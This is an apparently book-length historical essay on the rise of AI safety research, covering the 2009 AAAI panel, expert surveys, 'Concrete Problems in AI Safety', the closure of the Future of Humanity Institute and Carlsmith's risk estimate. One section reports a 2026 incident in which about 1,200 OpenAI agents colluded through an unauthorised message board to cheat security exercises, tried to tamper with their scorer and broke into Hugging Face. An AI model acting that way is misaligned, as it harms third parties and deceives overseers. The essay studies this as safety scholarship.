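By 2026 AI companies were trying to measure the feedback loop that Good had described in 1958. For most of the years in between, people who built AI systems left the subject to futurists and novelists. Even scientists who worried about global disasters could be dismissive. Burden and colleagues report that the British astronomer Martin Rees, in his book *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven.

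Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued from general principles, which gave AI researchers little to test. Some researchers later restated part of the danger as problems in ordinary machine learning that they could test.

### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI instructed the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", and mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity in the instructions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. Its 25 members were leading AI researchers, such as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were not members.

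The panel's members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of modifying genes. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these questions wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to shorter-term problems.

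Horvitz and Selman recommend explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but do not explain this themselves. They come closest when they remark on the pace of progress. The biologists of 1975 had faced sudden advances and had recently halted some experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect an ultraintelligent machine later, but it does not show that Good's argument is mistaken.

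The panel's recommendations were more useful than its reassurance. Members agreed that researchers should develop better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some also wanted clearer definitions of "intelligence explosion" and its possible varieties, so that researchers could estimate how likely each was. Other recommendations concerned privacy, legal liability, and machines that can explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. The panel also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn and reason, and it wanted work on defences to begin before anyone had seen such an attack.

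### What the experts expected

A panel reports what its members can agree on, which may hide a wide range of opinion. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of people (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked what would follow.

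| Group | Replies | Year by which such a machine is as likely as not (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of an existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
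| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Across all replies, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. These figures exclude answers of "never", which 16.5% of respondents gave for the 90% mark.

The last row of the table depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at the conferences on general intelligence, who attended because they wanted to build machines with general abilities. Their median date was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other groups' medians were eight to ten years later. If each group counted equally, the average chance of an existential catastrophe would be 14% instead of 18%.

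Sceptics may also have been less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got answers from three. None of the three gave unusually late dates overall, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics were under-represented.

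The most cited authors are the most informative group because they weren't selected for their interest in the question. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, so they largely shared the panel's doubts about a sudden explosion. But they gave an even chance of it following within 30 years, and on average an 8% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. A few very worried people could account for that average. Still, someone who sees an 8% chance of such a disaster has good reason to want research on preventing it, even without expecting an explosion.

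Researchers in the field had disagreed about this before. Müller and Bostrom recount that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs thought it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Some AI researchers had worried about the danger for forty years without it becoming a research subject.

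### A letter that sceptics could sign

About five years after the panel, Selman gave a talk on how opinion had changed. He wrote in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that a good fraction of AI researchers now thought progress was speeding up dramatically, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that relied on something else to supply perceptions, and neural networks could now do that. The core ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s, but they had needed far more computing power and data.

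Selman added that nobody had predicted this advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This greatly weakens the panel's reassurance, which its members had based on the slow pace of a field that was about to speed up. It shows that eminent researchers could not forecast their own subject five years ahead, but not that an intelligence explosion was likely.

He found no agreement on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain dangerous experiments and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder. One of those techniques, face recognition, already existed. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them.

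In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a meeting in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research of this kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) quotes the letter's central request, for work on "how to reap [AI's] benefits while avoiding the potential pitfalls", and gives the number of signatures as 8,600. A research agenda attached to the letter covered accidents and several other topics.

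The wording explains much of the support. "Pitfalls" can mean a program that treats loan applicants unfairly or a machine that exterminates humanity, and signatories did not have to say which they meant. The request was for research, so people who wanted AI to advance quickly could support it too. Members of the 2009 panel could have signed without changing their minds, because the panel had already asked for research on verifying how systems behave. The 8,600 signatures are therefore evidence of broad support for safety research but poor evidence of how many signatories feared superintelligence.

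The institute also funded research, and one of its first grants supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Many researchers were still uncomfortable with the larger question. In *Transcript*, an interview with Dario Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where speakers repeatedly insisted that the talks should deal only with short-term issues.

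### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Chris Olah wrote the paper with Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. All six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford or Berkeley. Olah (2016) announced the paper in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in machine learning research.

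"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues trace accidents to three causes. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but take too much time or money to check often, which creates the problem of scalable oversight. Or the system may have the right objective but learn badly, causing harm while it experiments or when it meets unfamiliar conditions. The paper illustrates all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

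| Problem | How the robot might go wrong | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Have an agent move a block among randomly placed vases, and test whether it learns to avoid them without instructions |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision | Build simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perceptions, and look for learning methods that still pursue the real goal |
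| Scalable oversight | It throws out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because people are too busy to answer questions about every object | Show an agent its reward in only 10% of episodes, and test whether it learns nearly as fast |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build environments with many kinds of trap that a careful agent could foresee |
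| Distributional shift | It takes habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Train a speech recogniser that knows how unsure it should be about noisy or accented speech |

A robot rewarded only for moving a box has no incentive to avoid breaking a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything it might damage. To prevent such side effects, Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing any change the robot makes to the world. The simplest version penalizes the difference between the present state of the world and its starting state, but this would also lead the robot to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This is a poor baseline when doing nothing is itself harmful, for example if the robot stops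 while it is carrying something heavy.

The paper also considers penalising influence, using a measure called empowerment, which is how much control, in bits, an agent's choices give it over what happens next. A button that cuts off power to a million houses scores only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A harmless dial with 1,024 distinguishable settings would score ten. The paper acknowledges that the idea would not work as written, but readers can see where it fails and try to improve it.

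In *reward hacking*, the system finds a solution that earns a high score but defeats the purpose of the task. One source is what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Designers might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, because it normally uses more when it cleans more, and the robot could then pour bleach down the drain. Another is that a computer has to calculate the score, so a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with the calculation. An evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit, for example, had already produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

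Amodei and colleagues suggest several remedies, including isolating the agent from its score, capping the score, and using a second AI system to look for cases where a high score does not match human judgement. Designers could also plant tempting weaknesses as trip wires and stop any agent that exploited one. But Amodei and colleagues warn that a capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere. This warning is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, restated as a weakness in a testing method.

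*Scalable oversight.* The best measure of a clean office might be how satisfied its owner would be after inspecting it for several hours, but nobody can do that thousands of times during training. The robot could instead learn which quick signals predict the result of a full inspection, such as the owner's answer when the robot asks whether the room is clean. If the owner occasionally does a full inspection that includes looking under the rug, hiding dirt there makes the quick answer a worse predictor of the inspection result, so a robot trained this way has a reason not to hide it.

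*Safe exploration and distributional shift.* A system has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, but some mistakes are permanent. Programmers can tell a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but they cannot list every way of wrecking a power grid. Distributional shift, the last problem, arises when a system trained under one set of conditions has to work under another. Amodei and colleagues want such a system to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. Speech recognisers of the time often transcribed noisy recordings wrongly but with high confidence.

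### How the paper handled extreme risk

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge the fear of superintelligence and cite Bostrom's book, but write that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They think doing so could make discussion needlessly speculative, and cite critics including Ernest Davis, who reviewed Bostrom's book. They also credit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with studying several of the same issues, though "at a more philosophical level".

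"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not deny the larger danger. It predicted that the problems it described would matter more as AI systems became more capable and independent, and that solving them would probably help against both short-term and long-term risks. That is reasonable, but none of the proposed experiments tests it. The paper says that designers can often correct reward hacking in simple systems "without too much harm" as they try one version after another. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared a system that nobody could correct after the first serious mistake, and a method that depends on repeated corrections might not help with that.

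### What researchers gained

A student can run the oversight experiment on a simulated pole-balancing task, comparing an agent that sees only some of its rewards with one that sees them all, and publish the result. A reviewer who thinks the intelligence explosion is nonsense can still judge whether the experiment worked. Leike and colleagues soon built simulated environments in which researchers could compare their methods on several of these faults.

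The paper also answered a common objection. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written to rebut the sceptics, quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety measures for general AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Littman believed that engineers have to study safety in context. The cleaning robot provided a context, because reinforcement learning already existed and already went wrong in these ways. Researchers could therefore agree with Littman and still start work on these problems immediately.

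However, the connection to ordinary research meant that work on safety could also speed up AI progress. Amodei and colleagues point out that learning from occasional rewards would be useful even apart from safety. Developers later used a related technique, learning from human judgements, to make language models into helpful chatbots. Such work makes AI systems easier to direct but also more useful, which attracts money for further development. Anyone worried mainly about the speed of progress has to weigh the better control against the acceleration.

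### What the restatement left out

None of the five problems depends on how fast AI improves, so people who disagreed about an intelligence explosion could work on them together. But speed does affect which solutions are adequate, since one that takes several attempts to get right will work only if there is enough time to make them.

The robot's designers also have no competitors. They can keep testing until they are satisfied, without the risk that another company will sell an untested robot first. Vinge's argument about competition therefore still applies. Solving the five problems would make it easier to build safe systems, but would not ensure that every developer did so.

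The paper's definition of an accident compares a system's behaviour with what its designer had in mind. If a robot does exactly what its designer wanted and this harms other people, the harm is not an accident under this definition. Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness, privacy, misuse and policy, but treated these as related, separate topics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real-world cases to find aspects that the original definitions did not adequately address.

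### The arguments change

As researchers took up these problems, the reasons people gave for worrying about AI were also changing. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), written at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, compared the case in *Superintelligence* with later ones. Bostrom's book made alignment the main source of danger and assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive through a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Adamczewski shows that the book's case depends heavily on this jump, because without it a single system is less likely to gain power over everyone else, and people might solve the alignment problem by trial and error.

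Christiano, in his scenario of a gradual loss of control, and Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI progress but were still concerned about alignment. Other people had turned to dangers that did not involve alignment, such as misuse or a war between great powers. Adamczewski wanted people who prioritized AI to make clear which argument had persuaded them. However, a commenter on Adamczewski's work pointed out that countries would race to build AI largely because they expected sudden progress to reward whoever was first, so one of the newer worries still relies partly on the old assumption.

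It can look suspicious when people change their argument but keep their conclusion. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* accepts that some explanations for such a shift would be weak evidence against the importance of the subject. Other explanations are harmless, such as readers having misunderstood the original arguments or their defenders having only changed the emphasis. The shift is at least a good reason to check whether the new argument can support the conclusion on its own.

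Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the same institute, made such a check in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He questioned, among other things, the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single, very general system appears in a world otherwise much like today's. If AI instead advances smoothly, people can correct the faults of weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Garfinkel concluded that the classic arguments did not justify the confidence many people had drawn from them, but he still thought the risks deserved more work.

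Small experiments are most valuable if AI develops gradually, as in the scenario Garfinkel described. Researchers can learn from the cleaning robot if weak systems fail in the same ways as powerful ones, but they may learn very little from it if a dangerous system arrives suddenly and fails in new ways. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues did not have to decide which was more likely, although the value of their programme depends on which one happens.

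### Reward hacking in 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offered a partial test. The company was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. During the exercises, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

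Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to find out what the agents had done and why. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce flags without doing the exercises.

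The agents could have stopped there, but they had read a description of the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated to get its flag. So they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted answers to particular exercises or access to shared computers.

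Much of this resembles what Amodei and colleagues had warned about in 2016. They wrote that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, that capable agents might interfere with how their scores were calculated, that an agent that found an easy source of reward would not be inclined to stop, and that hacks could go unnoticed inside a larger system. More recently, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had also found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power.

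The test itself made cheating more likely. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* cited the investigators' estimate that roughly 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, and argued that impossible tasks are one of the most reliable ways to provoke reward hacking. Someone who knew the research on reward hacking could therefore have found this fault in the test before any agent ran it.

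But the incident differed from reward hacking as the 2016 paper defines it, in which a system finds an easy way to maximise the objective its designer wrote down. These agents already had the flags and went on to attack another company because they were mistaken about the scorer. A perfect scorer might not have prevented the attack, since the agents were responding to the scorer they imagined. Their designers also needed to limit what the agents would do for a better score. That is closer to the problem of side effects, which the 2016 paper treats separately, using a broken vase as its example of damage.

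The paper also gave little warning of cooperation on this scale, because its robot works alone. The paper's advice to isolate an agent from its score assumes that the agent cannot get help from hundreds of others. Some of OpenAI's agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, though many of these already expected to fail. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis fits this behavior better, because he expected agents to seek resources and made an exception to self-preservation for software agents with copies. But an engineer could not have used his theory to identify which exercise to remove from the test.

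Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, and at least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* likewise quotes the finding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". It would therefore be wrong to treat the incident as a small takeover, but the victim was in much the same position whatever the motive. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

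The concept of reward hacking therefore helped explain why the agents began to cheat, but it was a poor guide to how far they would go and did not address who should investigate. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, although it said elsewhere that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators relied on AI to read about 1,300 records of agents' work, mostly using a model that had played a minor part in the attack. They could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI had put off limits even to its own researchers. So nobody outside the company could reproduce the failure under controlled conditions and test a remedy, as Amodei and colleagues had recommended in 2016.

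## Who has worked on broad strategic questions, and why so few

Researchers could work on the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) without deciding whether AI would advance gradually or in a sudden jump. Funders and governments had to at least guess, because the answer affects which work is worth funding. Much of the sustained research on such questions came from the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford University in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. Open Philanthropy needed answers to decide what to fund.

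### The search for crucial considerations

In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) gives a history of the institute, where he worked almost from the start. Much of its research was a search for "crucial considerations", which are facts or arguments that radically change the expected value of a course of action. His example is discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste had followed this pattern, since it began with a case for developing technology quickly and ended with a case for putting safety first.

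A study of particle accelerators shows how the method worked. Some people feared that an accelerator might create something that would destroy the Earth, and physicists had calculated that the risk was tiny. Three of the institute's researchers pointed out that the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic can be larger than a very small calculated risk. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and the true risk in those cases is one in ten thousand. The errors then contribute a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. This does not show that accelerators are dangerous, but it does mean that a second, independent argument for safety could be much more useful than refining the original calculation.

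The institute also applied the method to its own plans. It began by studying the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. By about 2010 its members had concluded that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes, and most of them moved on, although academic interest in enhancement was still strong. Later they decided that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because somebody would still have to get companies and governments to use it, so in 2017 they set up a programme on the governance of AI.

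For its first few years the institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. It grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but these included administrators, a team working on biological risks and philosophers studying population ethics, so the number who worked on AI strategy was much smaller.

The institute's money came from very few sources. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, paid for the first three years, and the Oxford school he had endowed supplied about 60% of the institute's funding up to 2016. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each. By Sandberg's figures, these sources gave roughly £4.4 million in total. In 2018 Open Philanthropy made a single grant of £13.3 million, about three times that total.

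Several organisations grew out of the institute. Its governance programme became its largest team and left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute's administrator helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and became its first executive director. In 2006 the institute helped launch the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which hosted the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and later gave rise to the forum LessWrong. Ough writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that dozens of former staff work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. He thinks others would have invented AI governance without the institute, but later and with fewer trained people.

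### Two accounts of the closure

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on the Faculty of Philosophy, the department to which it belonged. Its closing statement describes "increasing administrative headwinds" and a freeze on fundraising and hiring that the faculty imposed from 2020. Sandberg reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He says the freeze drove out the lead researchers and most of the promising junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

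The university said much less. In its statement to Ough, it said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It recognised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. The statement gave no reason for the freeze. Bostrom reports that the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

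Some former staff partly blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes the institute did not invest enough in university politics.

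In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The scandal cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. A person the university had consulted about the institute's future says in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the scandal. But the scandal may still have driven away allies when the institute needed them.

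The two accounts are less at odds than they seem. The institute outgrew its faculty and eventually employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A department has little reason to spend its administrators' time on work that it doesn't rate highly. But the choice of subject was probably not enough by itself to close Bostrom's institute, since the Global Priorities Institute, which studied large questions in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, stayed open longer.

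### Multiplying six probabilities

Open Philanthropy commissioned long reports that its staff called worldview investigations. Each report tries to give a best-guess numerical answer to a fundamental question, such as when somebody will build AI that transforms the world or how hard alignment will be. The answer is provisional, but it has to take everything relevant into account. A report often takes between one and five years of full-time work. The organisation's reports on the timing of advanced AI alone ran to about 355,000 words.

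Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher on its staff, wrote one of the best known, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand how they would benefit from gaining power over people. He split the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

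| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
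| This leaves almost all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the steps before it. A reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong and work out what follows, as with Chalmers's premises. But small changes to the probabilities can change the result considerably. Lowering all six by ten percentage points gives less than 2%, while raising the first five by ten points and the last to 100% gives nearly 13%. Few people can tell whether their estimate for a step like the third should be 30% or 50%, so even someone who accepts Carlsmith's reasoning could reach a wide range of answers.

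Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own estimates. Nate Soares of MIRI gave probabilities that multiplied to more than 77%, while David Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, arrived at less than one in a million. Most of the other reviewers' estimates were between about 0.5% and 65%.

Soares also criticised the format. Yudkowsky had used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of dividing an outcome into many steps and assigning each a modest probability, which can make almost anything look unlikely. To reach 77% in six steps, a person must give each step about 96% on average, which feels overconfident even to someone who would have accepted 77% if asked directly. People also tend to forget that the later probabilities should rise once they assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if builders face strong incentives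 and find safe designs much harder, things are already going badly. However, a single direct estimate can hide a weak step, and Thorstad doubted that anyone had given good reasons to expect AI systems to seek power on such a scale.

The reviews showed why people disagreed, although the estimates did not converge. Without the reviews, Soares and Thorstad could have read each other's arguments for years and not discovered how much they disagreed about one particular step. Knowing why people disagree is useful to a funder but not sufficient, because a 5% risk and a one-in-a-million risk justify very different budgets.

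### How few is few?

Estimates of the number of people working on AI safety depend on what counts as AI safety work. In 2025 Stephen McAleese listed the organisations in the field, estimated the relevant staff at each, and put the total at the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical safety and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. His figures for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

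Only some of the non-technical group study broad strategic questions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a list of such questions and estimated that fewer than 20 people worked on them full time across all organisations with more than one member. That is less than 5% of McAleese's total of 400 for the field in the same year. If the share had stayed the same, there would have been at most about 55 such people in 2025. Karnofsky was giving an impression rather than counting people, but as the head of the main funder he was better placed than most to know who they were.

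A third count covers governance in the United States. In 2025, the head of an advocacy group went through public websites and LinkedIn profiles, sorted people by job title, and split managers' time between categories.

| Group | Year | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, worldwide | 2025 | About 600 |
| Governance and other non-technical work, worldwide | 2025 | About 500 |
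| Governance researchers, United States | 2025 | 202.5 |
| Governance advocates, United States | 2025 | 55.75 |
| People answering broad strategic questions, worldwide | 2022 | Fewer than 20 |

The American count excludes professors without a post at a policy institute, government employees and most students. It also excludes the 22 staff of Epoch AI, because they mostly study trends in AI capabilities rather than how to govern AI. Yet those trends are some of the best evidence about how fast AI will advance, which is one of the broadest strategic questions.

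The person who made this count also complained that most governance research is too abstract, because it makes general predictions or weighs types of policy without discussing any particular law. If that is right, many of the 202.5 researchers already work on something broader than legislation. But an analyst can discuss the pros and cons of international agreements without concluding whether the world needs one. Karnofsky would still not have counted most of these researchers, because he wanted people who try to reach an answer, such as a probability that alignment will be very hard.

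Technical work also overlaps with strategy. METR's investigators run experiments, so they would be counted as technical researchers, but their report on Anthropic helped to answer whether AI is speeding up AI research. Economists who study growth, or political scientists who study arms races, may contribute to strategy without appearing in any of these counts. The number of people who occasionally help is therefore much larger than the number whose job is to reach an overall answer.

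### Why so few

Karnofsky thought few people worked on broad strategic questions because the questions are vague, open-ended and intimidating. One is how hard alignment will be. He thought funders could spend heavily on persuading governments and companies to cooperate if there were good arguments that it will be very hard, or help the most responsible developers move faster if there were good arguments that it will be easy. Another question is what result in alignment research would deserve a prize of $1 billion. A third is how bad a world run by misaligned machines would be compared with a human dictatorship.

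Some of these questions contain smaller ones that are easier to answer. Karnofsky's list included the speed of takeoff, and by 2026 Cunningham and colleagues had turned part of that question into a threshold that could be tested with companies' data. In 2017 Flynn, who recruited staff for the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme, called this work "disentanglement", in which a researcher takes an enormous, badly defined question and finds questions within it that other people can answer by ordinary methods. He cited Bostrom's work as the model and thought that a shortage of people who could do this was holding up the whole field, since policy had to wait for strategy. But nobody has found a measurable part of the question about dictators and machines, so the size of the questions explains the shortage better in some cases than in others.

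Slow feedback is probably a more general obstacle. Saif Khan wrote a series of papers on the supply chain for computer chips, and a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy who followed the series could not tell from the first five papers whether they were making any strategic progress. They added up to a solid case for particular policies only around the eighth paper, after about two years. Khan's subject at least had factories, prices and trade figures to check, while someone forecasting disaster by 2070 has nothing comparable.

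Flynn thought good disentanglement was easy to recognise once somebody had done it, and compared it to a great novel. But a novel can be great without being true. Colleagues who admire an analysis are reacting to its clarity, which is valuable but doesn't show that its conclusions are right. Karnofsky's advice to beginners has a similar gap. He suggested trying a question for a day to see whether one managed two hours of solid work, then for four weeks to see whether one managed about 60 hours. This tests persistence, which is necessary, but some evidence of the work's quality would come only later, from other people's comments.

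Few people can teach the skill. Flynn admitted he could not do it himself and had no idea how others did. He thought past success was the only good sign of talent, and he advised people to read widely, choose a topic and "do magic". One reader wrote that the essay had both made him aware of the problem and discouraged him from helping with it. Another searched the websites of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples of the work.

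The institute found that applicants for its jobs were often too attached to narrow topics, so in 2018 it started a two-year programme to train young researchers. It gave its recruits short contracts so that it could take a chance on people who might not fit, and by Sandberg's rough estimate it offered 30% of them an extension. This suggests that the institute could not reliably spot the right people in advance either. The hiring freeze then stopped it from taking on new scholars. Karnofsky was less worried about training. He thought that a talented generalist with no background in computing could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. If he was right, a lack of expertise was not the main barrier in 2022, though his estimate also implies that very few people had tried to survey the subject.

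The best-supported explanation is that no discipline rewards the work. Sandberg recalls that in the early years the institute had to take on less relevant projects to pay its bills, and to write papers that other academics would recognise. Outside members of its appointment panels wanted such papers from new recruits too. Senior researchers from outside philosophy were almost impossible to hire. After 2014, when funding came with fewer conditions, the same people spent far more of their time on broad questions, as one would expect if conventional rewards had been holding them back.

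A different community rewarded the work, but it drew on a narrow group of people. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people influenced by effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, had built a culture in which recruitment and research support each other. They studied its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Flynn's essay fits their description closely. He urged readers to go to effective altruist meet-ups and hoped for a "strong self-reinforcing career network". This culture let young people build a reputation by writing about AI strategy on a forum. It also meant that capable political scientists who disliked the movement's assumptions had little reason to join, and that people often judged work whose assumptions they already shared.

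Lack of money stopped being a good explanation around 2017. The institute left a large part of the £13.3 million grant unspent because the faculty could not process the hiring and then stopped it. In 2022 Karnofsky complained that funders had money but could not find enough well-supported uses for it. Still, for many years most of the money came from one organisation, and researchers whose conclusions would embarrass it had few other places to apply. This may have discouraged work on some questions even when there was plenty of money.

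The results are also hard to act on. In 2017 Flynn could think of only three or four recommendations that governments could safely follow: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid an arms race, and perhaps set up international research projects in neutral countries. On most other matters he advised waiting for a clearer picture. He had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness and competition law might make AI more dangerous and that invasive surveillance might make it safer, but governments cannot act on such arguments until someone has worked out how much weight they deserve.

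Another reader of the essay objected that waiting has downsides too, because governments would make policy on AI whether or not the strategists were ready. The institute had its own example of failing to act in time. Early in the pandemic, one of its researchers, Jan Kulveit, led a successful forecasting project and wanted to extend it to warn the whole world of a second wave. A donor offered the money, but accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university.

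### Perhaps the work yields little

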